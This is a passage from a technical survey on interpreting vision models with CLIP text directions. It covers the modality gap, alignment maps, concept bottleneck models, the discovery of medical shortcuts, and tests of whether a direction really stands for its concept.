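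Finally, captions usually omit details that the image encoder may record, such as a photograph's lighting or cropping. Yi and colleagues credit Schrodi and colleagues (2025) with the view that this imbalance of information creates the gap. The imbalance isn't necessary for a gap, since one also formed between encoders trained on identical photographs. But it could still explain why images and texts differ in more than their averages.

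### Why a constant shift is not enough

Suppose the toy photographs also have a fourth coordinate that records their cropping, which is either 0.3 or -0.3, and that this coordinate is 0 for every text. Its average is 0, so centring doesn't change it. A centred dog photograph is at (0.3, 0, 0, 0.3) and the centred word is at (0.3, 0, 0, 0). Their cosine is 0.71 instead of 1, and the fourth coordinate still distinguishes the photograph from the word.

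Similarities also depend on where the image and text averages end up. Liang and colleagues shifted images and texts towards each other, but did not remove the part they then had in common. In the original three-coordinate example, a full shift of this kind puts both dogs at (0.3, 0.45, 0.45) and both cats at (-0.3, 0.45, 0.45). The dog image now has a cosine of 1 with "dog", but its cosine with "cat" is 0.64, rather than the -1 that centring would have given, because the common part adds to every similarity.

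Tests on real models also show that moving the averages is a crude repair. Liang and colleagues got small improvements from adjusting the gap, but they had to narrow it for some datasets and widen it for others. Yi and colleagues shifted the embeddings of one version of CLIP, which reduced the angle between the two averages from 75° to 7° but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 89.0% to 81.0%. Deleting the few coordinates that contribute most to the gap lowered accuracy to 14.9% and still left an angle of 72.5°. Their own method, which projects images and texts onto a subspace that both use, reduced the angle to 5°. Its accuracy was 86.4%, higher than with the other two methods but lower than with unmodified CLIP.

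One can also retrain the model. In CLIP's ordinary loss, every wrong pair consists of an image and a text, so the model can make all wrong pairs less similar by moving images and texts apart. In their xNCE loss, Mager and colleagues swap some image and text embeddings in each batch, so some wrong pairs consist of two images or two texts. The table gives their results after fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs.

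| Fine-tuning method | Distance between averages | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 15.5% |
| Extra terms proposed by Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of embeddings swapped | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of embeddings swapped | 0.05 | 46.3% |

The model with the smallest gap is by far the worst classifier, and two methods that reach the same gap differ by more than ten points. So the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether text directions pick out the right images. Fahim and colleagues reported that zero-shot classification improved when they added terms that spread the embeddings out and pull true pairs together. They fine-tuned a different version of CLIP with embeddings of only 32 to 128 dimensions, which may explain the disagreement.

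### Separating shared directions from the rest

If images and texts differ along many directions, a repair has to find those directions and leave the shared ones alone. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They start from what they call the iso-energy assumption: if images and texts share a concept, its average squared activation should be the same in both. With $z_k$ for the activation of feature $k$,

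$$\mathbb{E}_{images}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{texts}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

A feature for "dog" should pass this test, and a feature for bad cropping should fail it.

Their autoencoder builds each embedding from 20 directions, which it picks and subtracts one at a time, much as TextSpan does with descriptions. To favour shared directions, they add a small term to the training loss that rewards an image and its caption for having similar lists of activations:

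$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SAE} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{image}, z_i^{text}\big)$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. Below this value the term has almost no effect on CLIP, and above 0.001 the autoencoder satisfies it trivially, with features that are active for every input.

A term that rewards sharing might produce shared concepts that aren't in the data, so they first tested it on synthetic data with known directions. When the data contained no exactly shared directions, the ordinary and aligned autoencoders did about equally well, with average cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.81 between their features' activations and the true ones. When the data did contain shared directions, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. The extra term therefore helped without producing false shared concepts, though 0.52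 is far from full recovery.

They then trained both kinds on one million embeddings from each of six dual encoders: two sizes of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The aligned version reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as the ordinary one, but it split them into different features. Most of its features were active for both images and texts. A few text-only features were very strong and nearly parallel to one another, and almost every text activated one of them. These correspond to the constant offset in the toy example. Weaker single-modality features responded to things like badly cropped pictures or lists of names.

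This result suggests that the earlier finding that most autoencoder features respond to only one modality was partly a product of how researchers trained the autoencoders. Dhimoïla and colleagues make the stronger claim that shared features account for the whole match between images and captions, but their figures support this less well for some models than for others. In the smaller CLIP, shared features accounted for 4.2 times as much of the match as single-modality features, up from 0.33 times with the ordinary autoencoder. In SigLIP 2, the ratio rose only from 0.7 to 1.5.

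They also give a reason why CLIP can work despite the gap. Write an image embedding as $s + a$ and a text embedding as $t + b$, where $s$ and $t$ hold shared content and $a$ and $b$ hold what is specific to images and to texts. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared content, then

$$(s+a)\cdot(t+b) = s\cdot t$$

and removing $a$ and $b$ leaves every dot product between an image and a text unchanged.

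In real encoders this is only approximately true. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the single-modality features and measured how often an image's own caption still ranked first. The rate stayed at 96.4% in the larger OpenCLIP, but fell from 90.9% to 89.1% in the larger CLIP and from 88.2% to 76.0% in the smaller CLIP, so their statement that removal does no harm is too strong. Plain mean-centring did better on this test, with 89.8% for the smaller CLIP, while the shift used by Liang and colleagues gave 70.4%.

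Removal merges the two distributions, whereas centring does not. In the smaller CLIP, a measure of the distance between them fell from 0.68 to 0.36 after removal but was 0.69 after centring. Removal also carried over better to new data. With averages computed on web images, the averages of COCO's images and captions in the smaller CLIP were 0.35 apart after centring and 0.15 apart after removal. An analyst who centres embeddings should therefore compute the averages on data similar to the data the rule will apply to.

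Merging matters most for anyone who adds a text vector to an image embedding, because the sum should still look like an image embedding. One test used FashionIQ, where the task is to find a garment from a photograph of another garment and a description of the difference. Adding the whole text vector produced sums that a simple classifier could tell from real image embeddings with 86% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Adding only the vector's shared features lowered that accuracy to between 61% and 77%, where chance is 50%. Search recall hardly improved, rising from 0.681 to 0.683 for the smaller CLIP and from 0.794 to 0.812 for SigLIP.

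All these results concern the autoencoders' reconstructions, which lose a good deal of information. Reconstructed embeddings from the smaller CLIP classified ImageNet with 35% accuracy, compared with the 63% Yi and colleagues measured for the model's original embeddings. Subtracting the texts or centring seems safer for a rule that only compares two concepts in one image.

### Do relations between concepts carry over?

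Text directions would be of little use for images if "dog" related to other concepts differently in text embeddings than in image embeddings. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, using WordNet's tree of nouns. In a well-ordered space, "dog" is closer to "labrador" and every other kind of dog than to anything outside the dog branch. For each concept, they calculated the percentage of outside concepts that violate this order by being at least as close to it as its most distant descendant, after allowing for outliers. For images, they represented each concept by the average embedding of its pictures.

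Images had some of this order before any training. Raw pixels had 26.5% violations, compared with 51.0% for a shuffled tree. An untrained CLIP image encoder had 27.9%, and the trained one had 3.0%. Text embeddings had many violations before training and few afterwards, so they acquired the order while CLIP learned to match them with images.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the image embeddings stay fixed and only the text embeddings change. People caption a picture of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the caption "dog" occurs with many breeds, and training pulls its embedding towards the average of them all. With a strong penalty $\lambda$ on long text embeddings, the best embedding for concept $k$ is approximately

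$$a_k \approx \frac{N_k}{\lambda}\big(\bar z_k - \xi_k\,\bar z\big), \qquad \xi_k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{N}{2MN_k}$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average of the $N_k$ images with that caption, $\bar z$ is the average of all $N$ images, and $M$ is the number of concepts. If every concept has equally many captions, then $N_k = N/M$ and $\xi_k = 1$. The text embedding then points from the average image towards the average picture of the concept. An analyst with labelled pictures would get the same direction by averaging the dogs and subtracting the overall mean.

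From this they proved that, if noise and the overall image mean are small enough, the text embeddings violate the tree's order no more often than the images violate or nearly violate it. The model also implies that concepts that never occur in a caption all receive the same text embedding, so they can't be told apart by name.

They suggest that the subtracted mean also explains the modality gap, since images contain $\bar z$ and texts lack it. But this can explain only the offset of the images, not that of the texts. If all captions are equally common, the model's text embeddings average to zero, whereas Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between CLIP's text embeddings.

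Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) also tested text vectors by turning them into pictures. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they used Gemma 3 4B, a generative vision-language model from Google. They took the model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Then they adjusted a plain grey image in 600 steps until its own vector at that layer, also centred, pointed the same way. This kind of optimisation easily produces noise-like images that only one model responds to, so they built the image from coarse and fine components, shifted it at random and added noise. They then asked another model, GPT-5, what the image depicted.

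At the first of Gemma's 34 layers, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Earlier work had found images and text aligned only in the middle and late layers. Although training had never explicitly matched images and text, a vector computed from a word alone contained enough visual information to draw a recognisable animal. Steering a model's output in one modality with a vector found in the other requires this kind of match.

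The result is weaker for most concepts than for animals. GPT-5 received the category as a hint, and with only four seasons to choose from, a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Recognition failed at every layer for famous people and nationalities, although Wybitul and colleagues note that the optimisation may have caused some drawings to fail, so their figures are a lower bound. Recognition also collapsed at layers 15 and 20 in Gemma, but not in InternVL 3, another generative model, which they tested on animals. Some images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, but the researchers did not count them.

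## How can the direction be applied to a different vision model?

A text direction is defined in the embedding space of the dual encoder that produced it. Engineers usually want to check a different model, such as a classifier trained on labelled photographs, whose embedding space has different coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. So one can't take the cosine between CLIP's vector for "wheels" and an image embedding from that classifier without first mapping one space to the other.

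Moayeri and colleagues found that a single linear layer does this surprisingly well. They pass the same images through both encoders, which gives two embeddings per image, and fit an affine function (a matrix $W$ plus an offset $b$) that predicts CLIP's embedding from the other model's:

$$W, b = \arg\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|W f_{enc}(x) + b - g_{img}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This function is the alignment map. The images in $D$ need no labels or captions. About a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to map three models to another vision model. The strength of a concept with text direction $v$ is $\cos(W f_{enc}(x) + b,\, v)$, and each new concept requires only a pass through the text encoder.

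The restriction to affine functions is deliberate. A more flexible function could work out a concept from scattered clues in the embedding, and the result would then say more about the function than about the classifier. An affine map can only rotate, stretch, drop and shift what is already there. It also gives every text direction a counterpart in the classifier's own space. For an embedding $z$,

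$$v\cdot(Wz + b) = (W^\top v)\cdot z + v\cdot b$$

so $W^\top v$ is the text direction translated into the classifier's coordinates.

Moayeri and colleagues measure the quality of a map by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target embeddings that the map predicts, and by retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the target model's classifier head on mapped embeddings divided by the target model's usual accuracy. A target model that normally scores 80% and scores 72% on mapped embeddings has a retained accuracy of 90%. $R^2$ was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. This may be partly because the directions of greatest variation in the embeddings often correspond almost one to one between models, though this did not hold among vision transformers trained on class labels.

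One could also train the map directly for accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tried this, using CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet class names as the classifier head. Zero-shot accuracy was about 5% better on tasks related to ImageNet but 11% worse on unrelated ones, presumably because the map could discard information that didn't help distinguish the ImageNet classes. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained on task accuracy produce embeddings unlike any the receiving model normally gets, even between identical layers. Matching embeddings directly avoids this, so retained accuracy is stronger evidence of a good map when the map wasn't trained to maximise accuracy. However, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), direct matching can be too strict because it penalises differences that the later layers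 ignore.

### Tests on models that never saw text

With the map in place, an ordinary vision model can do zero-shot classification. Moayeri and colleagues tested models trained only on ImageNet, which has about 0.3% as many images as CLIP's training set. Vision transformers trained without any labels reached 85% accuracy when sorting photographs into 17 broad categories. Most models classified colours more accurately than the CLIP model that supplied the text directions, but the colour test had only eleven plain patches, one per colour, so each patch accounted for about nine percentage points.

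Most models were barely better than chance at recognising digits, and CLIP itself struggled. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models don't encode what distinguishes one digit from another, since learning it would help them little on ImageNet. The map could also be at fault, because it was fitted on ImageNet photographs, which contain few digits. Training a classifier on labelled digits, using the same embeddings, would distinguish the two explanations.

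They also used the 28 attributes of RIVAL10 to check individual concepts. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the similarities predicted the human labels with an AUROC of 0.8, which means that an image with the attribute outscores one without it about 80% of the time (chance is 50%). They predicted parts of objects best, some almost perfectly, and colours worst, which is another reason to doubt the result with the patches.

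A concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone, needed only one more linear layer on top of the same 28 similarities. It reached 93.8% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the human attribute labels. The concept scores also help explain its mistakes. For example, it classified a truck as a ship largely because of the concept "blue", which came from the sky in the picture. The accuracy is weaker evidence for the concepts, because 28 numbers computed from a good embedding might separate ten classes whatever concepts they were named after. Repeating the experiment with 28 random directions would show how much the named concepts contribute.

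The map can also turn vectors into words. Moayeri and colleagues mapped three classifiers' weight vectors for ImageNet classes into CLIP's space and had a language model, GPT-2, produce one word for each. Human judges found the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases.

### Out of CLIP and back again

Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, mapping CLIP's text vectors into the vision model's space, and it worked less well. They attribute this to the difference in dimensions, since the map has to predict a ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers from CLIP's 512. The modality gap may also contribute, because the map is fitted on image embeddings, and text embeddings lie in a different region of CLIP's space.

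*TextCAVs* (2024) addresses this by training two maps, one from CLIP's embedding space to the target model's and one back, with a penalty when passing a text embedding through both maps doesn't recover the original. Mapping a concept's text embedding into the target model gives a concept vector, which can be used to calculate how sensitive each class score is to the concept. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an entry that used TextCAVs to look for trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a network, by comparing these sensitivities between the tampered network and a clean one.

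Testing how the original classifier responds to an embedding edited in CLIP's space also requires a map back to the vision model's space. Canizales and colleagues compared two ways to get one, and judged them with CAVs trained on labelled pictures in the vision model's own space. In one test, they erased "wheels" from images that had wheels and no ears. When they inverted the alignment map algebraically, the wheels score went from 0.93 to 10.6, which is meaningless. When they fitted a separate map from CLIP to the vision model, the score at least moved in the right direction, from 0.92 to 0.79. But erasing "ears" also lowered the wheels score, to 0.84, so more than half of the fall was not specific to wheels.

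Mapping a model's features into CLIP's space and back loses information even without any editing. On images that scored high for horns and low for wings, a ResNet18's horns score fell from 0.77 to 0.65. For VGG19, whose 4,096 features have to pass through CLIP's 512 dimensions, the horns score fell from 0.99 to 0.44 and the wings score rose from 0.00 to 0.33. An edit made through this mapping could change the classifier's prediction for reasons unrelated to the concept, so its effect needs to be compared with that of an unedited round trip.

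### When the mapped image and CLIP disagree

Mangal and colleagues define what a perfect map would be. A vision model and a dual encoder are faithfully aligned if there is a map $r$ such that

$$r\big(f_{enc}(x)\big) = g_{img}(x) \quad\text{for every image } x$$

They fitted an affine map from a ResNet18, a small image classifier, to CLIP on the training images of RIVAL10. On the test images $R^2$ was 0.786, so roughly a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings remained unexplained, which was enough to change some classifications. CLIP's zero-shot method classified one photograph of a plane as "plane", while the ResNet18 classified it as "ship". The ResNet18's embedding, mapped into CLIP's space and compared with the same class captions, was also classified as "ship". A photograph of a ship was classified as "ship" by CLIP, but as "frog" by the ResNet18 and from its mapped embedding.

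In both of these counterexamples to faithful alignment, the mapped embedding reproduces the ResNet18's own mistake, which is useful to someone who wants to study the ResNet18. "Faithful" here means faithful to CLIP, so under perfect alignment the mapped embedding would be CLIP's embedding, with no trace of the mistake. A very high $R^2$ is therefore not quite the right goal. Two photographs can't show how often the map preserves errors like these. It would be useful to know how often the mapped embedding matches the ResNet18 rather than CLIP, over all the images on which the two models disagree.

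Because any measure of concept strength needs validating against human judgement, Mangal and colleagues validate the mapped measure directly and don't require it to agree with CLIP. The comparisons they expected, such as trucks scoring higher for wheels than for ears, held about as reliably through the map as in CLIP.

### Does the map find a concept or supply it?

The harder problem is that regression will use anything that helps. Suppose a vision model records only whether there is a road in the picture, as $r = 1$ or $r = 0$, and nothing at all about wheels. Suppose also that CLIP's embedding has a coordinate that is 1 for pictures with wheels and 0 for the rest. If 90% of the road pictures used to fit the map contain wheels, and 10% of the others do, the least-squares prediction of that coordinate is

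$$0.1 + 0.8\,r$$

An empty road then scores 0.9 for wheels. The affine map works correctly, but the concept came from CLIP and the photographs, not from the vision model. Good average results on ordinary photographs don't rule this out, because roads and wheels tend to appear together in those too.

Several checks could show whether the mapped direction represents wheels in the vision model. The most direct is to test it on images that show wheels without the things that usually appear with them, or those things without wheels, such as wheels in a workshop and empty roads. Another is to fit the same map from a network with random weights, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests as a way to quantify unwanted learning by the map. If the untrained network also scores well on wheels, the vision model's training contributes little to the result. One can also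 compare $W^\top v$ with a CAV trained on labelled pictures in the vision model itself, though this reintroduces the labelling work and the risk of biased example pictures.

A concept can also be present in an embedding without affecting the classifier's prediction. Two recent methods keep the affine map of Moayeri and colleagues and add a step to account for this. FaithTrace, from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), measures how the prediction changes with a small move in the direction of a text. TEXTER, from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), isolates the features that matter for a decision and maps only those.

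In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) use a small non-linear network as the map. They train it to imitate CLIP's image embedding using information from all of a classifier's layers, because the last layer may have lost simple features such as colour. They also use the network to locate concepts in the image. For a ResNet-50, its hit rate was 0.44 for objects, compared with 0.22 for the better of two earlier methods, but only 0.11 for colours, compared with 0.27. A non-linear map can also more easily construct a concept that the classifier itself doesn't represent, which is the risk Moayeri and colleagues wanted to avoid.

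*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does not use CLIP, so its results don't depend on how CLIP represents images. Its method, TextUnlock, connects a frozen classifier to text and trains that connection to reproduce the classifier's own output probabilities. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The link between a concept and a class still comes from text, so "truck" may score well for "wheels" because the words are related.

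### Training a direction on CLIP's scores

A different approach uses CLIP to score a set of images for a concept. These scores, called surrogate labels, replace the human labels in training a CAV inside the target model. *LG-CAV* (2024) used a dual encoder in this way for image classifiers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to generative vision-language models, which have no fixed list of classes.

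They give the model a prompt, for example one asking whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, together with each of a few hundred images. For every image they record the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, at a chosen layer. With these activations as the rows of $A$, and the cosine similarities between the images and concept $k$ in $y_k$, the direction is

$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_{w}\; \|A w - y_k\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

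rescaled to length 1. The penalty $\lambda$ is necessary because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. The solution has a closed form, so the researchers could test the 20,000 most common English words along with a list of dermatological terms.

This method is closely related to the alignment map because a least-squares fit is linear in its target values. If one fits both on the same activations with the same settings, and CLIP's embeddings have length 1, then $\hat w_k$ before rescaling is exactly $W^\top v$, the text direction translated by the map. In practice the two differ because researchers use different images, layers and penalties. Surrogate labels make it easy to choose images from the domain of interest, here skin lesions instead of ImageNet. The problem of the empty road remains, as do any errors in CLIP's scores.

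To find out whether a concept matters, Janizek and colleagues calculate how much a small step along its direction changes the log-probability $S$ of the answer "malignant", averaged over the images:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{a_i} S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the rescaled direction and $a_i$ contains the activations for image $i$. The procedure is repeated on resampled sets of images, and a concept is kept only if its effect is significant after a strict correction for the number of concepts tested.

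The researchers first tried this on drawings of simple shapes, where they could control what the model relied on by fine-tuning it. Across eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, the correlation between the scores and the real effect of changing the feature was 0.53. Six pairs were above 0.6, and the two that concerned position in the image (left or right, top or bottom) failed. The words "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" gave no significant result, so the researchers switched to "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube". On real images, nobody would know in advance that the words needed changing.

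The next experiment is more convincing. It used models trained so that a feature counted against the answer, then tested them on images where that feature occurred together with the answer. A method that only correlates CLIP's scores with the model's outputs found the correct sign of the effect in 18% of cases, because the feature and the answer were correlated in the test images. The directions inside the model gave the correct sign in 92%. So the gradient does add information about the target model, whatever CLIP contributes to the labels.

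### Shortcuts in judging skin lesions

Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to OpenFlamingo, an open generative model. When the prompt included worked examples, one version became better at recognising malignant lesions on darker skin but worse on lighter skin. The concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). At least one of these two was significant in every setting except lighter skin with worked examples.

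The images that scored highest on these directions showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. Doctors mark lesions they already find suspicious, so a model can use the ink as a shortcut for predicting malignancy. To test this, the researchers added ink-like dots to generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in exactly the settings the method had predicted.

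Other directions had misleading names. "Collar", "neck" and "teeth" stood for lesions on the face or neck, and "hair" for lesions on the scalp. A larger version of the model gave lower probabilities of malignancy for generated faces and scalps than for plain skin, which could lead to missed cancers. On chest X-rays, "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors.

Janizek and colleagues conclude that the method is for generating hypotheses, which people then have to test. A wrong name for a direction does little harm in that use, because someone looks at the images before drawing conclusions. It would do a lot of harm in a specification, because an engineer who used this direction to check a rule about purpura would be checking for ink instead.

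### Describing neurons instead of fitting a map

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid regression altogether. For each neuron in a network, they collect the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crop them to the part that caused the activation. They embed the crops $\mathcal{E}_k$ with a dual encoder and average the results:

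$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k} g_{img}(x)$$

Each neuron now has a vector in the dual encoder's space, so one can search the neurons with a sentence. Because the target network's own activity selects the crops, the road is less likely to be mistaken for wheels if the cropping works. However, the method describes only neurons, not arbitrary directions. It works less well for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which were common in some of the networks tested.

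In an audit of the ImageNet class "ox", the researchers listed features that should matter, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and features that shouldn't. A ResNet-50 also relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training photographs show farmers at work with oxen. No neuron matched the breeds Angus or Hereford. The researchers generated pictures with a person, a cart and palm trees but no ox, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. In each of 26 further classes, at least one important neuron did not match any feature that should matter.

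They also examined a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma, using a dual encoder trained on skin lesions, and found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output raised accuracy on melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the network remained almost as sensitive to these features. A reddish tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by over 20%, and only retraining with artificially added rulers, plasters and tints made a large difference. Neurons other than the labelled ones evidently also carried the information.

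## How can one tell that a direction stands for its concept?

A text encoder returns a vector for any phrase, so having a vector for "wheels" is no evidence that it measures wheels. Researchers use four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest: they look at the images that score highest, compare the scores with human labels, check that concepts come out in the expected order, and alter something to see how the score changes. Many papers also cite the accuracy of a classifier built on the concept scores, which is very weak evidence.

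### Looking at the top-ranked images

The quickest test is to rank images by their cosine similarity to the direction and check whether the top ones show the concept. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which builds concept bottleneck models with CLIP, had annotators judge the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept. Ozdemir and colleagues also take consistent themes among retrieved images to confirm that their directions are visually grounded.

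An example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows the weakness of this test. Suppose a direction responds only to pets, and six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three top-scoring images all show pets, so the name "pet" gets a perfect score. But "animal" gets a perfect score too, although the direction does not respond to half of the animals. To tell the names apart, one has to look at the low-scoring images as well, as intersection over union does. It divides the number of images that both score high and show the concept by the number that do at least one of these, which gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

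Ozdemir and colleagues also checked where in the image a concept scores highest. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, "a blue-gray body" scored highest on the bird 96.7% of the time. The direction is therefore unlikely to be responding to the background, but a direction for "bird" would presumably score highest in the same place.

### Predicting human labels

If people have labelled images for the concept, one can compare the direction's scores with labels that were not used to build it. This comparison also covers low-scoring images. In a comparison of this kind, Moayeri and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.8 for the RIVAL10 attributes.

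The choice of measure matters when a concept is rare. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC because plain accuracy is misleading. If 1% of images show horns, a direction that never detects horns is 99% accurate. But AUROC has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show horns, and they rank 11th to 20th. Each outranks 980 of the 990 images without horns, so the AUROC is 0.99, yet none of the top ten images shows horns.

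Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, or adding as many false ones as there were true ones, and checking whether each measure's value fell. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity between scores and labels, F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Good labels are harder to find than good measures. The usual benchmark for concept bottleneck models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. Most researchers use a cleaned version, which gives every image of a species the same labels by majority vote. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual images on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, partly because legs and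 tails are often out of view. A model that recognises the species can get all of these labels right without using the part of the image that shows the beak. Concept accuracy well above 82% therefore suggests that the model predicts the species' usual attributes rather than those visible in the image.

Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. When they trained it on species-level labels, its scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head. This is possible because a bird's species can be identified from its head, and its wing features can be predicted from its species. Testing with labels for individual images rules out a simple look-up by species, but it can't reveal that a model relies on a proxy if that proxy appears with the concept in nearly every test image.

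### Expected orderings

Mangal and colleagues test directions by comparing concepts with each other. Their strength predicate $p > q$ is the statement that concept $p$ is stronger than concept $q$ in an image $x$:

$$p > q \;\text{ holds for } x \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \cos\big(g_{img}(x), v_p\big) > \cos\big(g_{img}(x), v_q\big)$$

A separate vision model is tested by putting its mapped embedding in place of $g_{img}(x)$. A predicate's satisfaction probability is the share of all test images of a class that satisfy it. With an ideal set of directions, every sensible predicate would hold for every image of the class.

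They used the 18 attributes of RIVAL10 as concepts. A concept counts as relevant to a class if annotators marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall), each of which should beat each of the 12 others, giving 72 predicates. Frogs have only one, "wet", which gives 17. If class $c$ has $k_c$ relevant concepts, the total over the ten classes is

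$$\sum_{c} k_c\,(18-k_c) = 522$$

Mangal and colleagues used the annotations only to write this list. An expert who knows that trucks should score higher for wheels than for ears could write it by hand. The expert would then need to know the class of each test image, but not which concepts it shows.

They describe the satisfaction probabilities, both in CLIP and in the mapped ResNet18, as consistently high for all classes except where "text" was involved. They show the rates for trucks and cars as heatmaps and give no overall average, but their verification experiments give some idea of the size, since these used only predicates that held for more than 95% of the training images. With CLIP, they checked 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. Only 12 of the 72 truck predicates have "text" as the stronger concept, so at least 23 others seem to have missed the 95% mark.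 The rates are high enough to show that the directions are related to their concepts, but the predicates are far from holding for every truck.

A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at the trucks that the ResNet18 classified correctly. The weak predicates included text over tail, text over horns and metallic over tail. Wording may be one cause, since the caption templates produce phrases such as "a photo of a text", and web captions that mention text probably describe signs or documents more often than trucks with company names on their sides.

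Hu and colleagues also found that "tail" beat "beak" in most trucks, although trucks have neither, and suggest that other concepts in the images may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that some phrases are closer than others to images in general. If "wheels" had an average cosine of 0.25 with all images and "ears" had 0.20, wheels would beat ears in many trucks even if neither direction detected anything. The list of 522 partly guards against this because it also requires ears to beat wheels in cats, which would fail if wheels had a fixed advantage. An analyst who writes only the truck rule should add the reverse rule for another class to get the same protection.

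An ordering tests two directions at once, on the scale a rule will use. But it is weaker than a label on each image in one respect, because the expected order comes from the image's class. A "wheels" direction that actually stood for "truck or car" would satisfy every ordering about wheels on the list. Ruling this out requires images that show wheels without a car or truck, or a car or truck without visible wheels.

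### Changing the image or the embedding

Editing an image can test whether a direction stands for its concept. If a direction stands for visible wheels, covering the wheels in a photograph should lower the score, and covering something else should not. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck model that keeps a vector for each concept as well as a score. Hiding the body part that a concept refers to barely changed the concept's score. They also cite work by Jeon and colleagues on label-free concept bottleneck models, which learn their concepts from CLIP's similarity scores. Those scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

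Covering part of a picture is an ambiguous test, though. The score may fall because the patch makes the picture unnatural, not because the concept is hidden. The score may also stay high because the rest of the picture makes the hidden part likely, just as most people would assume that a truck with its wheels hidden still has them. A high score would then be a failure for a rule about what is visible in the image, but perhaps not for a rule about what kind of object it shows. Adding the concept where it doesn't belong avoids this second problem, as when Janizek and colleagues put dots of ink on pictures of plain skin.

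One can also edit the embedding instead of the image, as Canizales and colleagues do when they erase a concept to see whether the prediction changes. This tests whether the classifier uses the direction, but a classifier can depend heavily on a direction labelled with the wrong concept.

### Why a classifier's accuracy is not a test

High accuracy in a concept bottleneck model is not enough to show that its scores mean what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random vectors and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts, taken from labelled pictures or from vision-language models, did only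 marginally better than models with the same number of random vectors. The results on CUB and CIFAR-10 were similar.

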